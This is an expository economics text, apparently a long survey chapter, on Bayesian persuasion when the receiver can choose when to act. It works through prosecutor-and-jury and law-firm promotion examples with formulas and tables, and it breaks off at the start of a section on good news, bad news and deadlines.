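# Persuading a receiver who can wait: information design when the decision-maker chooses the date

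## Persuasion when the receiver must act at once

Information design, also called Bayesian persuasion, is the part of economic theory that studies how one party, the sender, can influence the decision of another, the receiver, by choosing what the receiver will learn. The sender chooses a test or a disclosure rule, but offers no money and makes no threats. The receiver sees the results, knows why the sender chose that test or rule, and does whatever is best for himself. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out the underlying mathematics in the 1960s for repeated games, and *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) turned it into a general theory of persuasion.

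In their model the receiver sees one signal and then has to act. In many real decisions, the receiver can wait. A regulator can let a drug stay on the market for another year, and an investor can hold off until the next earnings report. When the receiver chooses the date as well as the action, the sender can try to influence both, and she may be able to delay the decision by promising information later. The receiver's freedom to wait could help or hurt the sender. The usual baseline for judging this is the static benchmark, which is the sender's best payoff when there is a single signal and the receiver must act at once.

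### Beliefs and signal structures

Start with a fact that the receiver does not know, such as whether a defendant is guilty. Economists call the possible answers states of the world. The receiver has a prior belief μ₀, the probability he gives to guilt before he sees any evidence, and the sender shares it. She then picks a signal structure, which is a rule giving the probability of each message in each state. A forensic test is one: it comes back positive with some probability if the defendant is guilty and with some other probability if he is innocent. After message m the receiver moves to a posterior belief, which Bayes' rule fixes:

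μ(m) = P(m | guilty) · μ₀ / [P(m | guilty) · μ₀ + P(m | innocent) · (1 − μ₀)]

The sender has a lot of freedom here, but the posteriors must average to the prior when each is weighted by the probability of the message that leads to it. Liang (2022) explains in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* that someone who expects new evidence to change his mind in a particular direction should have changed it already. So a test that sometimes makes the receiver more confident of guilt must at other times make him less confident.

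Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors Bayes plausible if it averages to the prior, and they show that signal structures can produce exactly the Bayes-plausible distributions. To reach posterior μₛ with probability pₛ, the sender sends message s in state ω with probability μₛ(ω) · pₛ / μ₀(ω). She can therefore choose the Bayes-plausible distribution she wants first and then work out the signal structure that produces it.

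### The prosecutor and the jury

Kamenica and Gentzkow's leading example is a criminal trial, which *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) still describes as the workhorse of the literature. The sender is a prosecutor. The receiver here is a jury, as in some later papers, although the original has a judge; the numbers are the same either way. Both start with a prior of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty. The jury gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

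At belief μ, the jury's expected payoff is μ from convicting and 1 − μ from acquitting, so it convicts when μ is at least 1/2 (by convention, a tie goes to the prosecutor). Without evidence, it acquits everybody and is right 70% of the time. If a test reveals the truth, it convicts the 30% who are guilty and is always right.

The prosecutor can get more than 30% of defendants convicted. Liang illustrates this with ten defendants, three guilty and seven innocent. A perfect test would put the three guilty defendants in a "convict" bin and the seven innocent ones in an "acquit" bin. Suppose the prosecutor designs a less accurate test that also puts one innocent defendant in the "convict" bin. Three of the four defendants in that bin are then guilty, and the jury still convicts all four. A second innocent defendant lowers the guilty share to three in five, and a third lowers it to three in six,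 where the jury is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. With a fourth, the share would fall to three in seven and the jury would acquit everyone in the bin. The prosecutor therefore stops at three innocent defendants, which yields six convictions out of ten.

This signal structure is a test with two results. If the defendant is guilty, the result is always "guilty". If he is innocent, it is "guilty" with probability 3/7 and "innocent" with probability 4/7. The result "guilty" therefore has probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and the posterior after it is 0.3/0.6 = 1/2. The result "innocent" has probability 0.4, and the posterior after it is 0. The average posterior is 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which equals the prior, as it must.

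No test can produce a higher conviction rate than this one. The jury convicts only if it believes the probability of guilt is at least 1/2, and its beliefs must average to 0.3, so the probability of conviction times 1/2 cannot exceed 0.3. The jury therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though it knows that most are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions.

All of this depends on the prosecutor having to report the result honestly. If she could announce anything, she would announce "guilty" every time, and the jury would learn nothing and acquit. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* compares a conviction rate of 60% with commitment to a rate of zero under cheap talk, which is talk that nobody can verify and that has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the commitment assumption here by citing the US Supreme Court's ruling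 in Brady v. Maryland, under which a prosecutor who fails to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused violates due process. They also prove that no other form of communication, with or without commitment, gives the sender more than their model does, which makes it a good baseline for the most that talk alone can achieve when the receiver must act at once.

### Concavification

The bins work for one example, but Kamenica and Gentzkow's general method is geometric. It uses V(μ), the sender's payoff when the receiver acts on belief μ. For the prosecutor, V(μ) is 0 when μ is below 1/2 and 1 from 1/2 upwards. A signal with two messages splits the prior into two posteriors, and her expected payoff is a weighted average of the values of V at those posteriors. On a graph of V, this average is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the points at the two posteriors.

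So the best signal is the one whose line passes highest over 0.3. Full revelation joins the point (0, 0) to the point (1, 1), and the line has height 0.3 there. Joining (0, 0) to (1/2, 1) gives a steeper line, with height 0.6. If we do this for every possible prior, the highest reachable points trace out the smallest concave curve that is nowhere below V. Finding that curve is called concavification, and the curve is usually written cav V:

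cav V(μ₀) = max E[V(μ)], over all distributions of posteriors with E[μ] = μ₀

For the prosecutor, cav V(μ) = 2μ up to 1/2 and 1 above it, so cav V(0.3) = 0.6. The sender gains from persuasion exactly when cav V is above V at the prior, which here means any prior strictly between 0 and 1/2. From 1/2 upwards, the jury convicts without further information. If V is concave everywhere, no signal helps the sender at any prior, and if V is strictly convex, she does best to reveal everything.

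The table compares the best signal with some others at the same prior.

| Signal | Posteriors (probability) | Convictions | Jury's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 (1) | 0% | 0.7 |
| Full revelation | 0 (0.7), 1 (0.3) | 30% | 1 |
| More proof than the jury needs | 0 (0.5), 0.6 (0.5) | 50% | 0.8 |
| Some guilty defendants cleared | 0.1 (0.5), 0.5 (0.5) | 50% | 0.7 |
| Best for the prosecutor | 0 (0.4), 0.5 (0.6) | 60% | 0.7 |

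The third and fourth rows show two ways of wasting evidence. If the jury is more than barely convinced when it convicts, the prosecutor could have included more innocent defendants among those convicted. If the jury still has some suspicion when it acquits, some of the acquitted defendants are guilty, and she could have used them to obtain more convictions. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that both lessons hold quite widely. The receiver is certain he is choosing correctly when he takes the action the sender likes least. When he takes one the sender prefers, he is typically indifferent between it and another action.

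### What the jury gets out of it

The last column of the table matters a good deal once the receiver can wait. Under the prosecutor's best signal, the jury's expected payoff is 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7, the same as with no signal. Of the ten defendants, the jury correctly convicts three and correctly acquits four. Acquitting all ten would also have produced seven correct verdicts.

The jury learns something but gains nothing from it, because the information never leads to a strictly better decision. At belief 0 the jury acquits, as it would have anyway. At belief 1/2 it convicts, but acquitting would have been just as good. Persuasion of this kind therefore leaves the receiver's expected payoff unchanged. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) relies on the same property in a model of a firm and its regulator.

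This result does not hold for all persuasion. Kamenica and Gentzkow also study a lobbyist who commissions research for a politician. If the lobbyist's favourite policy responds strongly enough to the facts, the lobbyist reveals everything and the politician benefits. Competition can change the result too. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*, Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020) consider a policymaker deciding whether to adopt a policy that is as likely to be harmful as beneficial. A single expert who always wants it adopted can recommend adoption every time, and the policymaker will follow the advice and be right half the time. Suppose instead that there are two experts, each with a small chance of sharing the policymaker's aims, and that the policymaker sees both signal structures before choosing one expert to hear. In every equilibrium, the policymaker then takes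 the correct action. So the jury gains nothing because the sender has no rival and wants the same verdict in every state.

The model also leaves out time. The jury sees one signal and then gives its verdict, and nobody can ask for more information. The prosecutor would not want a second test, because after "innocent" the jury is certain the defendant is innocent, and after "guilty" she already has her conviction. But after "guilty" the jury is exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and as Kamenica and Gentzkow remark, even a little more information would raise its payoff.

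### Adding a clock

To let the receiver wait, we replace the single posterior with a belief that changes over time. Let μₜ be the receiver's belief in guilt at date t. The rule about averages now has to hold at every date, so the receiver's expected belief at any later date, given everything he has seen so far, is his belief today. A process with this property is a martingale. In *Strategic Research Funding* (Escudé and Sinander, 2019), research findings trickle in continuously and each small change in belief has mean zero. In *Attention Capture* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2022), the sender can choose any belief martingale, so her signal structure becomes a plan for what to reveal at each date after each history.

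For example, suppose the jury's belief moves from 0.3 to either 0.2 or 0.4 on the first day, with equal probability, and then to either 0 or 1/2 on the second. A belief of 0.2 moves to 1/2 with probability 0.4, and a belief of 0.4 does so with probability 0.8. At each step, the expected new belief equals the current one. The belief ends at 1/2 with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, so each verdict is as likely as under the static signal, even though the information arrives over two days.

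The receiver responds with a stopping time, usually written τ, which is a rule for when to stop waiting and act, based only on what he has seen so far. For example, he can plan to stop when his belief first hits 0 or 1/2, but not on the day before bad news arrives, since that would require foreseeing the news. The date can be random because it depends on how the evidence turns out. Once he acts, he cannot reverse the decision.

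Waiting usually lowers the receiver's payoff. Koh and Sanguanmoo subtract a fixed amount c for each period, so a receiver who takes action a in state θ at date τ gets u(a, θ) − cτ. The receiver in *Best Garbling is No Garbling* (2025) also loses a constant amount per unit of time, and picks the stopping time with the highest expected payoff after that loss. Other papers use discounting instead. In the two-day example, a jury that waits to the end gets 0.7 − 2c, less than the 0.7 it could have had by acquitting at the outset.

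Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong (2024), in *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping*, put these pieces together in a form general enough to cover most of the cases of interest. Let U(μ, t) be the receiver's payoff from stopping at date t with belief μ and then acting as well as he can, and let V(μ, t) be what the sender gets when he does so. For a jury with a fixed delay cost,

U(μ, t) = max{μ, 1 − μ} − ct

The sender commits at the start to a belief martingale that begins at μ₀. The receiver knows this martingale and picks the stopping time τ that maximises E[U(μ_τ, τ)]. The sender chooses the martingale to maximise E[V(μ_τ, τ)], given how the receiver will respond. If there is only one date, this reduces to the static problem.

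Letting the jury choose when to decide does not raise the 60% ceiling on the probability of conviction. Its belief starts at 0.3 and still averages 0.3 when it stops, and it still convicts only at 1/2 or above, so the same one-line proof applies. A prosecutor who cares only about convictions, so that V(μ, t) is the same at every date, therefore cannot use delay to improve on the static benchmark. In this set-up, delay can help the sender only if she also cares about the date.

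The sender's payoff often depends on when the receiver acts. The sender has a time-increasing value if her payoff from a given action, or from a given final belief, is higher the later the receiver acts, so that V(μ, t) rises with the date t for each fixed belief μ. Orlov and colleagues give the example of product recalls. A pharmaceutical company sells a drug whose safety is uncertain, and the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration, decides when, if ever, to pull it. The company cannot pay the regulator to wait, but it can design trials and choose when to run them. In the simplest version, it earns one unit of revenue a month until the recall, so V(μ, t) = t, and the regulator's belief matters to the company only because it affects the recall date.

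A sender can also care about the action and the date together. Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong give her a fixed payoff for each action plus an amount that grows with time and may differ between actions. The prosecutor would then get 1 + h₁(t) from a conviction at date t and h₀(t) from an acquittal, where h₁ and h₀ both start at zero and increase. As they make the fixed gain from a conviction larger and larger, leaving h₁ and h₀ unchanged, the best plan approaches the static one, in which the jury's final belief is either 0 or 1/2.

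## What a signal is worth once waiting is allowed

Start with the jury alone, facing a stream of evidence that nobody has designed to persuade it. The jury knows which tests will report on which dates. Each day it can give its verdict or wait another day at a delay cost of c. Let Wₜ be the highest expected payoff it can get from date t onwards, leaving out the delay costs it has already paid. Then

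Wₜ = max{ max(μₜ, 1 − μₜ), E[Wₜ₊₁] − c }

A verdict today gives the jury a payoff of max(μₜ, 1 − μₜ). The jury can instead incur one more day's waiting cost and then act optimally on the evidence that has arrived. If the evidence runs out at a known date, the jury can solve the problem by working backwards from that date. The option value of waiting is the difference between Wₜ and the payoff from an immediate verdict. It is never negative, because the jury can always decide today, and once it falls to zero the jury has no reason to keep waiting.

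### The option value of waiting

Economists first studied the option to wait in decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry (1974) considered a planner who can develop a tract of wild land now or later, but cannot turn it back into wilderness. If the planner may later learn more about the benefits of preservation, he should be more reluctant to develop than a comparison of today's expected benefits implies, because leaving the land alone keeps both choices open.

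The same reasoning applies to a firm deciding when to build a factory. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, concluded that the firm should invest only when the cost of deferring the project exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. In the version published in 1983, he used this rule to help explain investment cycles. An event whose long-run consequences are unclear temporarily raises the return to waiting, and investment falls until those consequences become clearer.

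With the prior of 0.3, acquitting today gives the jury an expected payoff of 0.7. If each day of delay lowers the payoff by 0.1 and a test that reveals the truth is due tomorrow, waiting gives the jury 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The test is therefore worth 0.2 to a jury that can wait and nothing to a jury that must decide today. The table compares this test with weaker evidence that is also due tomorrow.

| Evidence due tomorrow | Gain before the delay cost | Gain after the delay cost | What the jury does today |
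|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor's best static signal | 0 | −0.1 | Acquits |
| Test that is right 75% of the time in either state | 0.05 | −0.05 | Acquits |
| Test that is right 85% of the time in either state | 0.15 | 0.05 | Waits |
| Full revelation | 0.3 | 0.2 | Waits |

The prosecutor's best static signal has no value to the jury, since it never leads to a verdict strictly better than acquittal. If the prosecutor scheduled the signal for tomorrow instead of today, the jury would acquit today and her conviction rate would fall from 60% to zero.

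In the literature, "option value" refers to more than one of these numbers. Arrow and Fisher's version, now usually called quasi-option value, is what learning adds to the payoff from waiting. A jury that waited a day would get 0.6 if it learned nothing and 0.9 if it learned the truth, so the quasi-option value is 0.3. The OECD likewise defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The 0.2 is the jury's overall gain compared with acquitting at once. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) showed that Arrow and Fisher's concept differs both from the value of information in the whole decision problem and from the option value in Bernanke's article. Here, the option value of waiting always means the overall gain, 0.2 in this case.

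Whether the jury waits depends on its belief as well as the delay cost. With the truth due tomorrow, it waits at any belief between 0.1 and 0.9, and if the delay cost falls to 0.05, the range widens to 0.05–0.95. Lehrer and Wang (2023), in *The Value of Information in Stopping Problems*, likewise find that a decision-maker who discounts the future and pays for each new signal should wait in more cases if he is more patient or the source is more accurate. They define the value of a source as the most its owner could charge for it, and show that the owner does best to charge everything upfront, because a fee for each use would discourage the buyer from using it as often as he should.

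### Why streams of evidence are hard to rank

In the early 1950s, David Blackwell worked out the standard way to compare two tests for a receiver who must act at once. Test A is more informative than test B if someone who has A's result can imitate B by adding random noise, without knowing the state. Economists then call B a garbling of A. Blackwell proved that B is a garbling of A exactly when every such receiver, whatever his payoffs, does at least as well with A as with B, and also exactly when A spreads the posteriors out more. Many pairs of tests can't be ranked this way because neither is a garbling of the other.

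When waiting is costly, a stream that contains more total information can be worth less to the receiver. Suppose one stream reveals nothing for four days and then reveals the truth, while another consists of a single test tomorrow that is right 85% of the time. At a cost of 0.1 a day, the truth is worth 0.3 but the delay costs 0.4, so the jury would ignore the first stream and acquit today. The test is worth 0.05 after the delay cost. If waiting costs less than 0.05 a day, the jury prefers the first stream.

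Renou and Venel (2024), in *Comparing Experiments in Discounted Problems*, study the same trade-off for someone who makes a decision every period and discounts later payoffs. They construct a case in which no single level of patience separates people who prefer a faster source from those who prefer a slower, more accurate one. One source has a tiny chance of revealing the truth in the first period and is certain to reveal it by the third. The other has, say, a 40% chance of revealing it in the second period and otherwise reveals nothing. A very impatient decision-maker prefers the first source for its tiny early chance, a very patient one prefers it because it is certain to reveal the truth eventually, and a moderately patient one prefers the second source.

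Even if one stream is at least as informative as another on every date, a receiver who can stop may prefer the other. Greenshtein (1996), in *Comparison of Sequential Experiments*, found an example in which a statistician prefers to see the less informative of two observations first. Whitmeyer and Williams (2024), in *Strong Dominance for Dynamic Signals*, give a version with simple numbers, which we can recast as a trial.

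The jury in this trial regards convicting an innocent defendant as ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so it convicts only if its belief in guilt is at least 10/11. Its prior belief in guilt is 4/5. There are two tests, a strong one that is right with probability 3/4 and a weak one that is right with probability 2/3, and their errors are independent. The jury sees one test today for free and can wait to see the other tomorrow at a small delay cost, below 4/195 (about 0.02). If the strong test comes first, the jury knows more today than if the weak test came first, and just as much tomorrow.

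With both results in hand, the jury convicts only if both point to guilt, which raises its belief in guilt to 24/25. If the tests disagree, that belief is at most 6/7, which is too low to convict. So if today's test points to innocence, the jury acquits at once, because tomorrow's test could not change the verdict. If today's test points to guilt, the jury waits. The order of the tests therefore affects how often the jury waits but not the final verdict. The strong test points to guilt with probability 13/20 and the weak test with probability 3/5, so the jury waits less often when the weak test comes first. Because it would rather not wait, it prefers that order.

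Greenshtein also found the condition that does rank streams for every sequential decision problem. Someone who observes the better stream must be able to imitate the worse one day by day. Each day he draws an imitation result using the real evidence so far and the imitation results he has already drawn, which he cannot change. In the trial, a jury that sees the strong test first can imitate the weak test today by flipping the strong result with probability 1/6. But tomorrow it would have to imitate the strong test in a way that fits the weak result it has already made up, and its remaining evidence is not good enough for that.

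Greenshtein proved that when the two streams contain the same pair of independent tests in opposite orders, seeing the strong test first is always at least as good only if the strong test is equivalent to the weak one plus independent extra evidence. Measurements with normally distributed errors have this property. One measurement with an error variance of 1 carries the same information as two independent measurements with an error variance of 2 each, so the receiver never loses by seeing the more precise measurement first.

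Whitmeyer and Williams add a stricter ranking that allows for whatever else the receiver may be learning. They ask when a subscriber to one newspaper is better off than a subscriber to another, given that both also hear things from friends and television. For this to hold, the better-informed subscriber must, on every date, either know the state already or know exactly what the other newspaper would have told him. He can then copy any plan that a reader of the other newspaper could follow, including when to stop. The two tests in the trial do not meet this condition, since the strong result leaves the jury unsure what the weak test would show.

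Letting the receiver choose when to stop can also reverse the ranking of two sources that it samples repeatedly. *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling* (Li and Liu, 2026) compares two pools of people who answer a yes-or-no question. Each answer from the crowd pool is right with probability 0.75. Each answer from the expert pool is blank with probability 0.9, and an answer that isn't blank is right with probability 0.999. The receiver starts out thinking yes and no equally likely, and either buys exactly twenty answers or decides after each one whether to buy another, buying twenty on average.

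| Chance of a wrong final decision | Crowd pool | Expert pool |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly twenty answers | 0.9% | 6.1% |
| Twenty answers on average, stopping when ready | 0.0017% | 0.0005% |

With exactly twenty answers, the expert pool does badly because there is a 12% chance that all of them are blank, which leaves the buyer to guess. A buyer who can choose when to stop keeps going until some expert answers arrive, so he uses fewer answers when the evidence comes early and more when it comes late.

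In this setting, a source's value depends on the average strength of evidence per answer. Li and Liu measure this strength by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[P(answer | true state) / P(answer | other state)] when the answer comes from the true state. It is about 0.55 for the crowd pool and 0.69 for the expert pool. They prove that, ties aside, one source is better than another in every decision problem once the cost per observation is low enough if and only if its divergence is higher for every ordered pair of states. At a cost of 0.1 per answer, however, a jury with a prior of 0.3 would not buy from either pool.

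The criterion changes again if the state keeps changing. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) gives a ranking, weaker than Blackwell's, that comes from a stopping problem of this kind. For tests with finitely many results, this ranking depends only on how extreme the posteriors can be, not on how often they occur.

Uncertainty about when evidence will arrive can also benefit the receiver. *Comparisons of Sequential Experiments for Additively Separable Problems* (Whitmeyer and Williams, 2024) considers a receiver who acts every period, gives less weight to later periods and is waiting for a single piece of information. He prefers a gamble over arrival dates to a certain date with the same average. A jury that gives one verdict has another reason to prefer the gamble, because it can stop waiting if the evidence doesn't arrive early. If the truth is worth 0.3 and the jury loses 0.1 for each day it waits,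 learning the truth in exactly three days gains it 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. If the truth is equally likely to arrive tomorrow or in five days, the jury waits one day. Half the time it learns the truth and gains 0.2. Otherwise it acquits and loses 0.1, so its average gain is 0.05.

### When the option to wait makes no difference to the sender

Now let the prosecutor design the stream. She could schedule evidence in any of these ways, and it would be surprising if none of them ever helped her. But there is a simple set of assumptions under which she cannot do better than one signal at the start, and cannot do worse either:

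- The sender controls all the information. The receiver learns about the state only from her signal structure.
- She can commit at the outset to the whole signal structure, including silence after a given date.
- She can produce any evidence she likes at date 0, at no cost.
- The receiver gains nothing from delay itself, so for each belief his payoff U(μ, t) is highest at date 0. If he is indifferent, he acts at once and takes the action she prefers.
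- The receiver's best action at a given belief is the same on every date.
- The sender does not gain from delay. For a given action and state, her payoff is never higher at a later date than at date 0.
- Both parties start with the same prior and update by Bayes' rule, and the state does not change.

A jury with a fixed delay cost satisfies the conditions on the receiver, because subtracting ct lowers the payoff from either verdict by the same amount. Discounting multiplies all payoffs by the same factor, so it also leaves the best action unchanged. But a receiver who discounts and expects a loss would rather postpone it, so discounting meets the condition on delay only if his payoff from acting is not negative. Koh and colleagues handle such cases by letting U(μ, t) include the option of acting at the best later date without learning anything more.

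If the sender does not gain from delay and the receiver's action at each belief does not depend on the date, then V(μ, t) ≤ V(μ, 0) for every belief and date. The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the prosecutor does not care about time, but the jury convicts at a belief of 1/2 today and at 0.4 from tomorrow. A belief of 0.4 is then worth nothing to her today but a conviction tomorrow. If she could get the jury to wait, she could convict 0.3/0.4 = 75% of defendants.

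The proof now takes one line and a construction. Take any belief martingale the sender might choose, and let τ be the receiver's best stopping time. Then

E[V(μ_τ, τ)] ≤ E[V(μ_τ, 0)] ≤ cav V(μ₀, 0)

The left-hand inequality holds because, whatever the receiver believes when he stops, the sender would have done at least as well if he had held that belief at date 0. The right-hand inequality follows from the fact that the receiver's belief is a martingale between 0 and 1. By the optional stopping theorem, no stopping rule can change the average of such a process, so E[μ_τ] = μ₀. The distribution of final beliefs is therefore Bayes-plausible, and the sender could have produced it with a single signal. A single signal gives her at most cav V(μ₀, 0), the static benchmark.

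To reach this limit, the sender runs her best static signal at date 0 and then reveals nothing more. The receiver knows that his belief will not change again, so waiting could only lower his payoff. He therefore acts at once, as he would without the option to wait, and the sender gets exactly the static benchmark.

For example, suppose the prosecutor discounts, so that a conviction on day t is worth 0.95ᵗ to her. One test at date 0 gives her a 60% chance of a conviction, which is worth 0.6. If she spread her evidence over two days, as in the earlier example, and the jury waited, the same chance would be worth only 0.6 × 0.95² ≈ 0.54. The jury would not wait, however, since the evidence is worth nothing to it.

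The construction works without assuming that the sender dislikes delay or is indifferent to it, or that the receiver's action is the same on every date. So the receiver's option to wait never leaves the sender below the static benchmark if the sender has full control, can commit and can produce evidence at once, and if the receiver gains nothing from delay itself. Under these conditions, the sender can always run the static signal and then stop.

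The upper limit on the sender's payoff is just as general, because the two inequalities do not depend on who supplied the information or on whether she could have promised it. So if V(μ, t) never rises with time, neither outside news, slow evidence nor a lack of commitment can raise her payoff above the static benchmark, provided that the other assumptions still hold.

| Assumption that fails | What changes | Sender's payoff against the static benchmark |
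|---|---|---|
| Sender controls all information | Outside news gives the receiver a reason to wait after her signal | Same or lower |
| Sender can commit to silence | The receiver may hold out for what she will reveal later | Same or lower |
| Evidence is available at once | She may be unable to run her best signal at date 0 | Same or lower |
| Receiver gains nothing from delay itself | He may postpone the decision even without news | Same or lower |
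| Sender does not gain from delay | A late decision may be worth more to her than an early one | Same or higher |
| Receiver's action does not depend on the date | The same evidence may persuade him later but not now | Same or higher |
| Both parties use Bayes' rule | The receiver's beliefs need not average to the prior | Either |

Silence matters so much because the result "guilty" leaves the jury indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and an immediate verdict gives it a payoff of only 0.5. If the jury expected to learn the truth tomorrow, from the prosecutor or anyone else, waiting would give it 0.9. The option value of waiting would be 0.4, so the jury would not convict today. When several assumptions fail at once, they can have opposing effects, as when a company profits from delay while its regulator receives outside news.

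### Receivers who neglect base rates

The proof relies on Bayes' rule for the claim that the receiver's final beliefs average to the prior. Kobayashi (2026), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, shows how splitting information into steps can help the sender when this claim is false. The receiver follows a rule that the economist David Grether proposed in 1980. With two states, it is

posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

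The likelihood ratio is the probability of the message if the defendant is guilty, divided by its probability if he is innocent. Bayes' rule is the case α = β = 1. If α is below 1, the receiver gives too little weight to what he believed before the message, which psychologists call base-rate neglect.

With the usual prior of 0.3, α = 1/2 and β = 1, the prior odds of guilt are 3/7, but the jury treats them as √(3/7) ≈ 0.65. The prosecutor can then report "guilty" for every guilty defendant and about 65% of the innocent ones, and still bring the jury to even odds. The jury convicts 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.65 ≈ 76% of defendants. A Bayesian jury would convict only 60%, because it would give full weight to the prior, which favors innocence.

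The prosecutor does even better if she first runs an empty test, one that gives the same result in both states. The jury's belief rises from 0.3 to about 0.4 although it has learned nothing. At the real test, the jury discounts its prior odds a second time, which raises them from 0.65 to about 0.81. The prosecutor can now get 81% of the innocent defendants convicted along with the guilty, and the conviction rate rises to about 87%. With two empty tests, it is about 93%. Kobayashi notes that the sender's payoff approaches 1 for any prior between 0 and 1/2 as the number of steps grows, and suggests that a result this extreme may call for a limit on the number of steps or a different updating rule.

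Some departures from Bayes' rule do not have this effect. In the same trial, Kobayashi proves that the prosecutor gains nothing by splitting the information if α is at least 1, whatever the value of β. More generally, the effect depends on whether the updating rule is divisible, meaning that the receiver reaches the same posterior whether he processes two signals together or one after the other. The sender is indifferent between one step and two in every environment if and only if the rule is divisible, given some regularity conditions and a requirement that conclusive evidence lead to the same belief from any prior. The rule is divisible for a receiver with α = 1, even if β makes him overreact or underreact to new evidence. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) also finds that divisible rules are the only ones consistent with Blackwell-style comparisons, so under any other rule dynamic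 information design strictly helps for some objective.

Kobayashi's receiver must wait through every step and decide at the end, which separates the effect of when information arrives from the effect of when he acts. A jury that lost 0.1 for each day it waited and could decide at any time might not wait that long. If it did not foresee the drift in its own beliefs, it would see an uninformative test as a day's delay with no benefit and acquit before the prosecutor reached her second step.

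## Outside news and the receiver's rising standard of proof

Most senders do not control all the news that reaches the receiver over time. Outside news gives him a reason to wait, as with the jury that expected to learn the truth tomorrow, so the sender must prove more to make him accept today.

*Dynamic Persuasion with Outside Information* (Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier, 2021) combines outside news with a deadline. Its example is a lawyer who hopes to become a partner. Each year her firm can promote her, dismiss her or wait, but it must decide within T years. Her record in court is outside news to the extent that better lawyers build better records whatever they do. But she can also affect how much the firm learns, either by pressing for results extremely favourable to her clients, which tests her ability, or by settling for safe, modest deals with prosecutors, which makes her ability harder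 to judge.

Each year the lawyer, who is the sender, designs any test she likes, and both sides see the result. The firm then promotes her, dismisses her or waits. If it waits, a piece of news arrives and the next year begins. In year T the firm must promote or dismiss her. Both sides discount the future by a factor δ per year, and neither can commit to what it will do later.

Suppose the firm gets 2 from promoting a good lawyer, 0 from promoting a bad one and 1 from dismissing either. The lawyer gets 1 if the firm promotes her and 0 otherwise. If the firm cannot wait, it promotes her when it thinks she is good with probability at least 1/2. The prior is 0.3, so the static benchmark is 0.6, as it was for the prosecutor. The firm's expected payoff is 1, the same as from dismissing her outright.

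Bizzotto and colleagues study two kinds of news. With perfect bad news, only a bad lawyer makes revealing blunders, with probability γ each year, so a year without one raises the firm's belief that the lawyer is good. With perfect good news, only a good lawyer has revealing triumphs, also with probability γ each year, so a year without one lowers that belief.

### The threshold in year 1

Take perfect bad news with γ = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and two years. In year 2 the firm promotes at a belief of 1/2 or more, because nothing further can be learned. In year 1, at belief x, promotion is worth 2x. If the firm waits and then promotes unless it sees a blunder, it gets 2 from a good lawyer, and 1 from a bad lawyer whom the news exposes. The two options are equally good when

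2x = δ[2x + γ(1 − x)], or x = δγ / [2(1 − δ) + δγ] = 0.45/0.65 ≈ 0.69

So the acceptance threshold in year 1 is about 0.69 instead of 0.5. The firm is indifferent between waiting and dismissal at a lower cutoff, where δ[2x + γ(1 − x)] = 1, which gives x = 0.55/1.35 ≈ 0.407. The firm waits when x is between the two cutoffs.

The lawyer could not lower the threshold by promising to stay silent in year 2. Any test she runs that year will be the static one, which is worth nothing to the firm, so the firm demands extra proof in year 1 only because of the news. With these payoffs, news with γ below 2/9 is too weak to ever make the firm wait, and the static result holds.

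Patience raises the threshold a great deal, to 0.96 at δ = 0.99. A lawyer who wanted a promotion in year 1 would then get one with probability 0.31, hardly more than if she revealed everything.

### Persuading now or keeping the firm waiting

The lawyer has two sensible plans. One is to try to settle the matter at once, with a test that moves the belief to either 0 or the current threshold, which is 0.692 here. Bizzotto and colleagues call her aggressive if she does this. Under this plan, the firm promotes her with probability 0.3/0.692 = 0.433.

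She can also be conservative, revealing less and keeping the firm uncertain until its standard drops. At the prior of 0.3 the firm would dismiss her immediately, so she has to raise its belief to 0.407, where it is just willing to wait. A test that moves the belief to either 0 or 0.407 raises it to 0.407 with probability 0.3/0.407 = 0.736. A firm that waits sees no blunder with probability 0.407 + 0.593 × 0.5 = 0.704. If it sees none, its belief rises to 0.407/0.704 = 0.579, which is high enough for promotion in year 2. Her payoff is 0.736 × 0.704 × 0.9 = 0.466, so she prefers this plan.

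| Lawyer's plan | Final beliefs | Chance of promotion | Lawyer's payoff | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static benchmark, no option to wait | 0, 0.5 | 60% | 0.6 | 1 |
| Same test, but the firm can wait for news | 0, 0.667 | 45% | 0.405 | 1.075 |
| Aggressive | 0, 0.692 | 43% | 0.433 | 1.167 |
| Conservative | 0, 0.579 | 52% | 0.466 | 1 |

The firm gains under the aggressive plan because its standard of proof is higher. It promotes her at a belief of 0.692, where promotion is worth 1.385, and dismisses her at a belief of 0, where dismissal is worth 1, so its expected payoff is 0.433 × 1.385 + 0.567 × 1 = 1.167. Under the conservative plan it either dismisses her at once, for a payoff of 1, or waits at a belief where waiting is also worth 1. The news is useful to a firm that waits, but the lawyer has chosen the belief at which the news's value just offsets the loss from delay.

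That exact indifference requires a prior below 0.407. At a prior of 0.5, the firm would wait for the news even without the lawyer's help, and its expected payoff would be 1.125. A conservative lawyer then moves the firm's belief to 0.407 or 0.692, but the firm's expected payoff is still 1.125. In this two-year case, a conservative lawyer's tests never raise the firm's expected payoff above what the news alone would give it.

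### Good news, bad news and the deadline

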